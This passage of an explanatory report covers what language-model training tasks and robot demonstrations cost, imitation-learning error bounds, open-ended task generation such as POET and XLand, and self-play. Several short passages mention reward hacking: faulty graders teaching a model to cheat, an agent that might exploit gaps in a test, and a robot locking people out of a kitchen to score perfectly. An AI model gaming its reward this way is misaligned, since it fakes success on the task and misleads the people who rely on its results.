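$7.50 × 64 = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 = $2,400 in total

The figure of 500,000 tokens was a forecast for 2026. The article, written in August 2025, estimated the average for advanced tasks at that time as about 100,000 tokens, which would reduce the total to $480. The table shows the budget under both assumptions.

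| | Tasks at $200 each | Tasks at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 10,000 tasks | $2 million | $20 million |
| Compute, at $2,400 per task | $24 million | $24 million |
| Spending on tasks per dollar of compute | $0.08 | $0.83 |
| Compute, at $480 per task | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Spending on tasks per dollar of compute | $0.42 | $4.17 |

The price of $15 per million tokens may also overstate the cost to a lab. It is what customers paid to use xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues chose it because a lab that uses its computers for training can't sell that computing power to customers. This makes sense if customers are waiting to buy it. Otherwise the lab's cost is only what it spends on running the computers, which is normally less than the selling price. Longer attempts or more training runs, however, would raise the estimate.

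The table leaves out the cost of the website copies. If each copy supports 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500.

Erdil and colleagues argue that a lab should not save money on tasks if it then wastes expensive compute on bad ones. Suppose every $2,000 task is useful, but some of the $200 tasks turn out to be worthless after the lab has trained on them. With compute at $2,400 per task, an expensive task costs $4,400 in total and a cheap one costs $2,600, so the cheap tasks are a better deal unless more than 41% of them are worthless. With compute at $480 per task, that threshold rises to 73%. The case for expensive tasks therefore depends heavily on the compute estimate and on how many of the cheap tasks are worthless. A task with a faulty grader can also be worse than worthless, because it can teach the model to cheat.

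Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. Several months later, the people Barber and Denain interviewed were still mostly seeing prices of $2,000 or less.

### Spending by a whole company

Estimates of Anthropic's spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by the news site The Information that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected that to grow three to five times going into 2026. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs, so it stands to gain from the market's growth, but its estimate is much lower than the figure in the news report.

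Anthropic's spending on compute is better documented. Epoch AI, using press reports, estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. Tens of millions of dollars spent on environments would equal at most about 2% of that. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. Even if Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on environments, that would equal only about a tenth of its spending on research compute, or less. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that total spending on compute and infrastructure then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

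These shares are smaller than most of those in the table because a lab's research compute budget also covers the initial training on text and experiments unrelated to the purchased tasks. For the tasks themselves, the human cost ranges from about a twelfth of the compute cost to nearly as much, if Mechanize's estimate is right, and can exceed it if compute is cheaper. For the company as a whole, the human cost is probably between 1% and 10% of the compute cost.

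A lab with billions of dollars for compute can afford many more tasks at these prices. Interviewees thought the bigger obstacle was producing more tasks without lowering their quality, and one founder said this kept the company from earning more. Their experience better supports Baker and colleagues' claim that hand-specified tasks will not scale than the claim that such tasks cost too much.

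## What demonstrations cost and where imitation stops

Learning from demonstrations avoids the work of writing a reward function but requires someone to do the task many times. For robots, this usually means a person steers the machine by remote control (teleoperation). The recordings become the training data for behavior cloning.

### From a steered robot to a policy

Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, describe how an operator records demonstrations with a robot arm mounted on a wheeled desk. The operator moves the desk to a new place, such as a kitchen, aims two cameras at the workspace and calibrates them with a checkerboard. The operator then enters every task the scene allows, and the software picks one at random for each episode so that easy tasks don't crowd out hard ones. To do the task, the operator moves a virtual reality controller and the arm follows. The system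 stores the camera images, the arm's state and the operator's command fifteen times a second. At the end, the operator marks the episode as a success or a failure.

An average DROID episode lasts about 17 seconds and yields about 250 observation-action pairs. Behavior cloning trains a network on these pairs to output the command the person gave. Many current systems predict a short stretch of movement at once. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies that take three camera images, the joint positions and a written instruction, and output the next second of movement as 30 sets of joint positions. After training, the network receives live images and its output moves the arm.

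### Why small errors grow

During training, every observation comes from a run that a person controlled. Once the policy controls the arm, its own actions determine what the cameras record next. Suppose the gripper closes slightly too far to the left and tips over a cup. If no demonstrator tipped over the cup, the recordings contain no example of how to set it upright, and the policy's next action is likely to be wrong too.

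Let ε be the chance of a wrong action in the situations that the demonstrator encountered, and T the number of steps in the task. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the policy gets through the whole task without a mistake 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake, so every later action is wrong as well. The chance that step t is still correct is then 0.99ᵗ, and the average number of wrong actions is

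100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

A policy that recovered immediately would make only 0.01 × 100 = 1 wrong action on average. Without recovery, a longer task makes a first mistake more likely and leaves more steps after it to go wrong. If ε is 0.001, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps raises the average number of wrong actions almost fourfold, from 4.9 to 18.8.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it,

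J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

Here J is the total cost of a run, with a cost of at most 1 per step, π is the learned policy and π* is the demonstrator's. In the example, εT² is 100, the highest possible cost of a 100-step run, so the bound guarantees nothing at this length. Many policies will do much better, but in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the length.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins with ordinary behavior cloning. The learned policy then does the task itself, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation that it gets into. Training starts again on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. The recordings gradually come to include the tipped cups. For a policy with error rate ε in the situations that it reaches by its own actions, the bound becomes

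J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεT

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can put things right at once, u is about 1 and the extra cost in the example is at most 1. If the arm has knocked a glass off the table and nobody can repair the damage, u may be as large as 100, and the bound is no better than before.

DAgger requires an expert to stay available during training. Allshire and colleagues used a variant to teach a two-armed robot to fold cardboard boxes. Their policy had already trained on thousands of hours of recordings from many tasks, including box folding, but could not fold a box. After they added ten more hours of box folding, with operators following a stricter procedure, the policy still scored only 24%. They expected more recordings to help, but judged that collecting so many for every dexterous task would be prohibitively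 expensive. Instead, they let the robot try and took over when it was struggling. Each round took 1 to 1.5 hours. Corrections made up about 30% of the first round's data and 15% of the second's, and the researchers describe them as crucial for good performance.

### When length stops mattering

The εT² bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked instead how many demonstrations it takes to learn a good policy. They found that under certain conditions a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one.

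A longer demonstration contains more evidence against a flawed policy. Suppose a candidate policy would disagree with the demonstrator on a random 1% of steps. Ten demonstrations of a 10-step task have a 63% chance of revealing at least one disagreement, while ten demonstrations of a 100-step task almost always reveal one. A flawed policy has more opportunities to go wrong on a longer task, but it is also easier to reject during training.

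Foster and colleagues show that after n demonstrations, the policy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most roughly

R × log|Π| / n

where R is the highest total reward that a run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. The number of steps does not appear in the formula. If the only reward is 1 for finishing, R is 1 whether the task takes ten steps or a thousand. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length but not to its square.

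For this result, the demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation, one of the available policies must match the demonstrator exactly, and the same policy must act at every step. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the demonstrators were trained agents, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

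Human operators are less consistent and do the same task in different ways, which makes their data hard to fit, so Allshire and colleagues asked for a stricter procedure. Foster and colleagues prove that the dependence on the square of the length can return when the demonstrator varies. Their theory so gives no reason to dismiss failures such as that of the block-stacking policy cloned from human recordings, which almost never stacked three blocks.

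### Hours, people and robots

The DROID dataset took 50 people in North America, Asia and Europe 12 months to collect. Using 18 robots, they recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations in 564 scenes, a total of 350 hours. That is seven hours of demonstrations per person in a year, although many of them probably had other work. They also recorded about 16,000 failures.

Collections have since grown much larger. AgiBot World, from 2025, contains 2,976 hours of recordings. In June 2026, Allshire and colleagues released 3,553 hours from 195 tasks, recorded at stations that cost $8,000 each, whereas the robot used for AgiBot World costs $30,000.

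Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *AIRoA MoMa*, report a much larger effort. They recorded 80,809 hours on 56 mobile robots, an average of more than 1,400 hours per robot, at eight sites in homes, shops and similar settings. After training, operators steered the robots from separate control centers by moving a device whose joints correspond to the robot's.

The researchers trained their model on only 15,952 of those hours, about a fifth. They kept 75 tasks, which covered roughly 38,000 hours, and then discarded recordings with faults such as delayed signals or corrupted video. After further training on five test tasks, the model succeeded in 60 of 70 attempts (86%) at individual steps. A public model that had not been trained on the 15,952 hours succeeded in 35 of 42 (83%) after training on the same five tasks. The public model had four times as many training updates on those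 tasks, so the comparison does not show that the extra data was useless, but it gives little evidence that the data helped.

### The price of an hour

Recent estimates of the cost of an hour of remote-controlled data range from $7.25 to $290. *SUN* (2026) assumes the lowest figure, which equals the US federal minimum wage and covers only the time spent actively recording. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the highest in *PyRUA-DataFarm*. They estimated labor costs in North America with the help of a language model, using a web survey and a log of their own recording sessions. They were proposing a replacement for remote control, so a high estimate favored their method. They also cite a quote of $117 in China.

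A simpler calculation starts from how much data people produce. According to *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), remote control occupied two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstrations per hour of one person's work. Zhang and colleagues assumed a wage of $40 an hour, based on job postings that offered about $22 to $55. Tesla's advertised pay was in the same range: Fortune (2024) reported that the company offered up to $48 an hour to people who would wear motion-capture suits to help train its robots. At $40, the labor for an hour of data costs

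(60 / 14) × $40 ≈ $171

At the wages in the postings, labor costs $94 to $236. The robot adds less than the labor if it is in constant use. Spread over 1,400 hours of recordings, an $8,000 station costs about $6 per hour and a $30,000 robot about $21, before repairs and rent.

At $171 an hour, labor would cost about $60,000 for all of DROID and about $14 million for the 80,809 hours, although wages differ in other countries. The ten extra hours of box folding would cost about $1,700, close to the top of the usual price range for one language-model task, and the robot still folded boxes badly.

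### Letting the operator play

Letting operators choose what to do is one way to get more from an hour of remote control. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch and colleagues, 2019), a person steers a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. The researchers call this play because the person imagines a result, such as a ball in a cup, and then brings it about, rather than moving the arm at random.

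Nobody has to label these recordings, because the final state of each stretch can serve as its goal. The policy trains on stretches of one or two seconds and learns to predict the actions the person took to reach that goal. A person can reach the same goal in several ways, such as placing, tossing or bouncing the ball into the cup, and a policy given only the goal may blend these into a movement that matches none of them. The method therefore also learns a compact code for each stretch, called a latent plan, which represents how the person reached the goal.

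*PLATO* (2022) criticizes the method for cutting stretches of play at random. Its own method picks out moments when the robot interacts with an object, and can use longer stretches of varying length. Both methods still need a robot and an operator for every hour of play recorded. Collecting play mainly saves the work of defining tasks, resetting the scene and labeling the results.

### Recording people without a robot

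People can also do the task with their own hands while wearing cameras or sensors, or while holding a gripper like the robot's. In the study that measured 14 minutes of remote-controlled data per person-hour, one person working alone recorded about 45 minutes of human video in an hour. People also finished each task faster by hand than by remote control, so the number of episodes rose from 38 to 214. At a wage of $40 an hour, each hour of this data costs about $53.

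A minute of human video may also train a robot better than a minute of remote control. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a policy trained on 30 minutes of human video succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 65% for one trained on 30 minutes of remote control. Replacing a quarter of the remote-control data with human video raised the success rate from 65% to 72.5%. *HumanEgo* attributes the advantage of human video to smoother movements, less idle time and broader coverage of the space around the robot.

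According to *HumanScale* (2026), data collection by remote control can grow only as fast as the number of robots and operators, whereas a headset can record ordinary activity and some video is already on the web. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that was trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. A second AI model wrote descriptions of all the recordings in about two weeks. Xiaomi still collected more than 7,200 hours of data with robots, partly because its model had to learn to control a robot's arms in addition to a handheld gripper.

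The robotics company Generalist announced its GEN-1 model in April 2026. It says that its dataset contains more than 500,000 hours of data and that the initial training used recordings from inexpensive devices worn by people, with no robot data. The model then needed about one hour of robot data for each result the company reports, such as folding boxes or packing phones. Success rates on these tasks averaged 99%, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% without the initial training. Generalist chose the tasks and acknowledges that other tasks did not reach 99%. GEN-1's training also included reinforcement learning and human guidance, so the hour of robot data may not include all the human work on a task.

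| Collection | Recording method | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| DROID, 2024 | Remote control | 350 |
| AgiBot World, 2025 | Remote control | 2,976 |
| Allshire and colleagues, June 2026 | Remote control | 3,553 |
| AIRoA MoMa, November 2026 | Remote control | 80,809, of which 5,025 are public |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Handheld grippers | More than 100,000 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Wearable devices | More than 500,000 |

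Collecting data with wearable devices still takes a great deal of human time. At 45 minutes of data per hour of work, 500,000 hours of data would take about 330 years of full-time work, though it would add much less work if people wore the devices while doing their usual jobs. The same data can also serve many tasks. Baker and colleagues' objection to collecting demonstrations skill by skill is weaker if each new skill needs only an hour with a robot. A later model may need even less. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that learns simple, short tasks from a single example without further training.

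Some skills still require recordings from a robot. Takanami and colleagues point out that handheld grippers capture only the hand, so they cannot show a mobile robot how to coordinate its base and arm.

### Replacing the operator with software

Zhang and colleagues used a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, to produce robot demonstrations. The agent receives a description of the task and one short recording of the robot in the real scene. It rebuilds the scene in a simulator and writes a program that does the task. Another agent writes the test for success and hides it from the first, which might otherwise exploit gaps in the test. A video model then makes the simulated episodes look like real footage.

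Across five tasks, policies trained on these episodes succeeded in 93 of 100 attempts with a real robot, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of remote-controlled episodes. With a new tablecloth and colored light, the scores were 87 and 46, respectively. An hour of data cost $107 on average, only slightly less than the Chinese quote. But most tasks need far less than an hour of data. Setup cost about $26 per task, and each episode then cost $0.80. The experiments covered only one type of robot. Demonstrations can also come from another agent that is still learning.

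### Getting past the demonstrator's skill

Behavior cloning trains a policy to match the demonstrator, so a perfect copy of someone who always takes a detour will take it too. The demonstrator's skill is therefore a practical limit, but the error bounds don't rule out an imitator doing better, since they only limit how much worse it can do.

An imitator can outperform the demonstrator when the demonstrator's mistakes are random. Suppose a demonstrator performs a ten-step task, choosing correctly 90% of the time at each step and erring at random otherwise. The demonstrator completes the task without a mistake 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. With enough recordings, a policy that always takes the most common action at each step would complete it every time. A policy that copies each action as often as it appeared would still succeed only 35% of the time. Neither policy would correct a mistake that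 the demonstrator makes consistently.

Filtering removes some bad examples before training. About 17% of DROID's episodes were failures, and a policy trained only on the rest imitates the operators' successful attempts. This helps if the failures came from poor decisions, but not if they came from bad luck, such as an object slipping. Filtering also cannot add a technique that nobody recorded.

Reinforcement learning can improve on demonstrations because the policy tries its own actions and keeps those that earn more reward. In the block-stacking experiment, adding it to the demonstrations made the arm reliable at stacking three blocks. Generalist reports that GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrations, partly because it learns from experience. The model folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier models took about 34. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games.

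Both filtering and reinforcement learning need a way to judge whether an attempt went well. If the task is folding a box, someone can write a simple check of the finished result. But a designer who wants to improve on human demonstrations of driving again has to decide how to weigh progress against the risk of a crash.

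## Does a task for one agent limit what it can learn?

Reinforcement learning can make a robot more skilled than the people it first imitated, but the reward limits what it can learn. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues describe the skills an agent learns alone as "inherently bounded by the task description".

Bansal et al. and Leibo et al. made similar claims about environments, but each of the three claims can be true or false independently of the others. For example, a program that produced endless environments would solve the "problem problem", but an agent trained in only one of them could still reach a maximum.

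| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| An agent stops improving once it has solved its task (Baker and colleagues) | A task that agents do not finish in practice |
| An agent's complexity follows that of its environment (Bansal and colleagues) | Complex behavior in a simple environment |
| People cannot build environments fast enough (Leibo and colleagues) | A program that builds them |

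Leibo and colleagues illustrate the limit with a one-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, which takes 72 stones and encloses the other 289 points. A player who discovers this has nothing left to learn. In ordinary Go, a second player places a white stone after each black one. The white stones block black's expansion, so the best place for the next black stone depends on what the opponent does. People have studied this two-player game for thousands of years.

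Both games use the same board, so the example also shows that a simple environment can lead to complex behavior. But solitaire Go is a very easy puzzle, so we can infer little from it about how soon an agent would learn all it can from a hard one.

### When every attempt succeeds

The formula behind much of the training of language models shows why a task stops being useful once every attempt succeeds. In the common method that *Explorer-Zero* (2026) describes, each attempt gets an advantage, a number that compares its reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task:

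advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and four out of eight attempts succeed. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. If all eight succeed, the average is 1 and every attempt differs from it by 0. All the advantages are zero, and the task does not change the model. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs typically add a tiny number to avoid dividing by it.)

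If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, a group of eight produces no signal with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of success | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

An agent that practices a fixed task moves down this table as it improves. An agent that plays an equally skilled opponent wins about half the time, so it stays in the top row if the opponent improves at the same rate.

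However, an agent may still have more to learn when a group produces no signal. At a success rate of 95%, two thirds of the groups are useless for training even though the agent still fails one time in 20. The grader may also fail to test a skill that the agent lacks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a training run in which the grader checked whether a model had given the right decision but not whether its reasons were correct. The model got the decisions right long before the reasons, and 137 of the 150 training steps produced no signal. A grader that also checked the reasons would have left the model more to learn. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) lists several methods for learning from groups in which every attempt succeeds, including one that adds a score for the quality of each attempt.

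A steady signal doesn't guarantee progress either. If two players choose at random in rock-paper-scissors, each wins half of the games that aren't ties. Individual games still produce positive and negative advantages, but these cancel out over time because no choice is better than the others. Leibo and colleagues point out that learners can also cycle through the same strategies. If one player favors rock, the opponent has a reason to switch to paper, which makes scissors the best reply, and then rock again, so the agents keep adapting to problems they have already met.

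### One reward in a complicated world

A task for one agent can be more complex than solitaire Go. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximizing a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, as long as the environment is rich enough. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which a person might judge by inspecting the kitchen now and then. To do well, they argue, the robot would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them, remember where they are, predict future messes from conversations, and encourage young children to make less mess. The robot could keep improving for a very long time even though its reward is simple to describe.

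They also argue that the choice of reward may not matter much. A squirrel that tried to survive as long as possible would need many of the same abilities as one that tried to avoid hunger, since both would have to move around, find food and remember where it is. If this is right, the difficulty of writing a reward function for each skill matters less, and most of the work is in designing the environment.

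*Reward is not enough* (2022) objects that maximizing cleanliness need not produce all these abilities. For example, a robot could get a perfect score by locking everyone out of a clean kitchen, without learning to recognize a fork. So a rich environment is not enough if the reward has an easy loophole. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails.

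"Reward is enough" gives only partial support to training without rivals. It discusses agents that learned to play Atari games or grasp objects, but its main example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. The paper also counts other agents as part of the environment. In one example, a squirrel has to bluff about where it has hidden its nuts because others might steal them. The paper therefore argues for a single reward in a rich environment, but some of that richness comes from other learners.

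Language models are a better test of tasks without an opponent, because a program can check their work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model on problems in Dafny, a programming language with a checker that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The model made eight attempts at each problem. Its average reward on problems held back from training rose sharply and peaked at 0.581 at step 430. After that, the model kept improving on the training problems without matching gains on the held-out ones. Over the full run, it went through the training set about 13 times and called the checker roughly 200,000 times.

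Further practice stopped helping the model with new problems while it still had room to improve on its training problems. It had probably begun to learn features of the particular problems in the set. A larger or more varied set might have raised this limit, which is different from the one Baker and colleagues describe. The paper acknowledges that the rise in reward doesn't by itself establish that the model had become better at verifying programs.

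Learning can also level off in one skill while another keeps improving. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers trained a language model on different numbers of chat prompts. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 71.6 to 76.4 with 1,000 prompts, but only to 79.2 with 5,000. Over the same range, a measure of the quality of its chat answers rose from 34.8 to 61.2. The larger sets also involved more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more prompts from that of longer training. But the mathematics score was still well below 100 when its rise slowed, so it didn't level off because the model had run out of problems it couldn't solve.

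### Harder terrain without an opponent

A program can generate new tasks so that an agent doesn't run out of them. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot to walk across. The robot has no opponent. It earns reward mainly for moving forward, and if it falls, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. A course counts as solved if the robot reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

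A short list of numbers describes each course, including the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of the ground. POET begins with one untrained agent on flat ground and repeats three operations:

1. It changes the numbers for existing courses at random to create new ones. It keeps a new course only if the agent assigned to it scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and gives priority to courses unlike those it has already made.
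2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It tries agents on one another's courses, and if a visiting agent does better than the resident, it takes over the course.

Each run kept up to 20 courses active at a time. The main runs lasted up to 25,200 rounds and took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

To find out whether this long process was necessary, the researchers trained new agents directly on courses that POET had created and solved, using the same learning algorithm. On three courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed. The agents had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling, and were no longer improving.

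The researchers also tried a more conventional curriculum, which started with flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles to the height and width of those on the target course. Agents trained this way, with as much computation as POET used, often solved the easier targets but failed on the harder ones. These comparisons favor POET to some extent, because every target was a course it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance.

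POET succeeded partly because it moved agents between courses. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the improved agent back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. The original agent, which had no reason to stand up on flat ground, reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. When the researchers turned off these transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

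POET eventually ran short of new tasks. *Enhanced POET* (2020) measured this by counting the courses that were suitably hard for even the best agents so far and that the system later solved. In the original version, the count leveled off after about 20,000 rounds, because the short list of numbers that described each course allowed only a few kinds of obstacle. The new version drew the ground with a small neural network that could become more complex. Its count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, though a little more slowly than at first.

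The new version also had a different way of measuring novelty and stricter rules for moving agents between courses. When the researchers tested these changes on the old kind of terrain, neither led to more varied or more difficult courses. This suggests that the richer terrain kept the process going. People had designed the program that generated this terrain, the robot's body, the reward and the limits for deciding when a course was too easy or too hard.

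### Changing the world, the game and the players

DeepMind's XLand generates tasks on a much larger scale and includes other players. Each task combines a three-dimensional world, a game and the policies of any other players (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). A program builds the worlds from blocks and ramps, and even a 9-by-9 grid has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

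The games are built from about 200 elementary conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere or seeing the opponent. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to see an opponent who isn't holding anything. Each player receives a reward of 1 on every step when its goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. If each goal has three alternatives, each made of three conditions, more than 10³⁷ different two-player games are possible. The researchers had to write the conditions and the rules for combining them, and the program could then assemble the reward functions.

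Most of these tasks would be too easy or too hard for any given agent. Before training an agent on a task, the system used ten episodes to estimate how well the agent did on it, and another ten to estimate how well a random policy did. It accepted the task only if the agent rarely scored very highly but usually did better than the random policy, and if the random policy earned little reward. In one comparison, turning off this filter reduced performance on the agents' weaker tasks by about 65%.

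DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million tasks, from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds, over 200 billion steps. At $200 each, the low end of the usual price for a language-model task, these would cost $680 million. The tasks in XLand, the paper's environment, are much simpler than language-model tasks, but the comparison shows how much a task generator can save once someone has built it.

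The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could complete. This is a low standard, since the agent only had to satisfy the goal on one of an episode's 900 steps. On a set of hand-designed tasks, it satisfied its goal on an average of 585 steps, at least 65% of the best possible result.

Agents also got better at games they had never practiced. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the agent during its final stage of training and had them play hide-and-seek against one another. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, although they had not trained on the game or against these opponents. The researchers suggest that the agents learned the relevant skills in other games, such as those where one player had to see another who was pursuing a different goal.

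XLand doesn't show how much of this depended on having other players. The first opponents did nothing or moved at random, and the best agent from each generation joined the pool of players for the next. As training went on, the filter selected stronger opponents and more competitive games, which suggests that these were useful. But the researchers never removed the other players in their main comparisons, only the filter, the population of agents or parts of the learning method. DeepMind wrote that the range of possible environments and the agent's neural network would still limit learning.

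### What rivals can add

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of more competition more directly. Their agents lived on a map where they had to find food and water and could attack one another, and they received a reward of 1 for each step they stayed alive. The researchers trained groups in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents at once, then put pairs of groups together in the same worlds. Agents from the larger group always survived longer. In a separate test on a single fixed map, agents explored more of the map when there were more of them, because they spread out to avoid competition.

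The larger groups also contained more separately trained species, one for every 16 agents, so their advantage may have come partly from the variety of opponents and not just the number. Either way, the reward and the rules stayed the same, which supports Bansal and colleagues' view that other agents can make a simple environment more demanding. They designed their experiments with wrestling and penalty kicks to show this.

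Yet Suarez and colleagues were more cautious. They called competition a "curriculum magnifier" and argued that it cannot produce diverse and interesting behavior in an environment that doesn't support it. They compared this to nature, where jungles contain more kinds of life than deserts. Igor Mordatch, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the wrestling and hide-and-seek papers, so this caution came from within the same line of research.

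Suarez and colleagues argued by analogy and did not compare the same amount of competition in rich and poor worlds, but simple games support their point. In tic-tac-toe, every game is a draw once both players have learned to play perfectly. Leibo and colleagues likewise expect competition in games with few strategies to settle into an equilibrium, while Go and chess have so many strategies that self-play can keep finding new ones. Agents playing hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps went through no more than six stages of strategy. Wang and colleagues went further and wrote that no amount of competition on a fixed task, even Go, would produce an AI that could write poetry or invent mathematics.

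A richer environment takes work to build. Suarez and colleagues adjusted the rules of theirs several times to balance its different activities, as designers of commercial games do. Competition can get more training out of each environment, but people still have to design the environments or the programs that generate them.

A fixed task limits what an agent can learn, whether or not other agents are present. The agent stops improving when it can reliably earn the highest reward, and often sooner, because it gets stuck or because practice on the same problems no longer helps with new ones. A well-matched opponent or a program that generates new terrain can keep a task difficult, but what the agent can eventually learn still depends on the worlds and rewards that its designers have made possible.

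## How competition between copies produces its own training tasks

With self-play, researchers in principle only have to write the rules of one contest, instead of a program that generates tasks. Training repeats five steps:

1. Choose an opponent, such as the newest version of the agent or one saved earlier.
2. Play a game, or thousands of games in parallel.
3. Reward the winner and penalize the loser.
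4. Update the policy so that the actions that led to wins become more likely.
5. Store a copy of the new policy as a possible future opponent.

The simplest setting is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write φ(v, w) for how well agent v does against agent w, and require that

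φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

If v beats w in 70% of their games, φ(v, w) could be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and φ(w, v) would be −0.2. An agent that plays an exact copy of itself scores 0 on average, however good it is. The reward doesn't show whether the agent is improving, so researchers have to test the agent against other opponents.

### Wrestling, blocking and penalty kicks

Bansal and colleagues ran their physical contests with two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 motorized joints and a humanoid with 17. In all four contests, a win normally gives an agent a reward of 1,000, and a loss gives it a reward of −1,000.

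| Contest | Aim | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the opposite side before the opponent does | Both agents lose 1,000 if neither arrives |
| You Shall Not Pass | One agent runs for the far side and the other blocks it | A successful blocker that has fallen over gets 0 |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Both agents lose 1,000 in a draw |
| Kick and Defend | One agent shoots at a goal and the other defends it | A successful goalkeeper gets 500 extra for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing |

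Because both players can lose at once, these contests are not strictly zero-sum.

The agents learned skills that no part of the reward described. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise its hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck. Humanoid wrestlers adopted a stable stance and used their heads to knock each other over. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step out of the way at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right to fool the goalkeeper before shooting. Many of these skills are useful only because of what the opponent does. For example, ducking doesn't help a runner until a blocker raises its hand.

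The researchers did not choose these skills, and repeated runs often produced somewhat different ones. A run might therefore produce a wrestler that charges when the researcher wanted one that dodges.

### Hints for beginners

A humanoid that moves at random falls over almost immediately, so it hardly ever wins by its own efforts. Bansal and colleagues got around this by giving the agents a dense reward at first and gradually replacing it with the reward for winning. At the final step of a game, the agent received

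rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R

where sₜ is the dense reward and R is the result of the contest. At every earlier step it received only αₜsₜ. The factor αₜ fell steadily to 0, usually over the first 10% to 15% of training. When αₜ was 0.5, for example, the humanoid's bonus of 5 per step for staying upright was worth 2.5, and a win was worth 500.

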